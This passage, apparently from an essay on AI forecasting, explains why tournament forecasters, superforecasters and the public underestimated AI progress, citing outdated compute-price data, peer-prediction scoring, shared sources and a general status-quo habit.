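Shared data was part of the cause. The people who wrote the tournament's question on the future price of computing power included a link to an outdated Wikipedia article in its description. According to notes Hadshar quotes, many forecasters used only that article, and some predicted future prices worse than those already available. On one team, five of the eight forecasters relied on faulty data.

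Superforecasters are also a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, according to Hadshar. Questions about years after 2030 would take too long to resolve, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Superforecasters did this better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This scoring method gives people a reason to think hard about the question, but it doesn't reward someone for having an unusual and correct reason to expect AGI early.

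The outside forecasters also knew the network's work. Several teams cited Cotra's report in their written reasons, and one explained that its higher cost estimates came from members who followed her. The rest had seen her argument and rejected it. Their disagreement is more informative than if they hadn't known her argument, even though she turned out to be closer.

Shared sources can't fully explain the error, because the public made a similar one without reading Cotra or belonging to a forecasting community. A general habit of expecting little to change is a likely cause. That habit works well for forecasting most political and economic questions, and in 2022 it matched common opinion about AI. A former Open Philanthropy grantee recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that between 2016 and 2020 the vast majority of people believed AGI was a long way off.

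The network's forecasts were biased in the same direction as the outsiders', but less so. Cotra's 2020 date now looks too late, and Todd's figures for 2026 were too low. Averaging insiders with outsiders in 2022 would not have canceled the error and would probably have increased it. But nobody could have known that at the time, and the same averaging would have improved a forecast about hydrogen.

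Errors about AI's effects on the world have been less uniform. Metaculus users slightly overestimated economic indicators before 2023. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were accurate on most measures but too low for AI companies' revenue.
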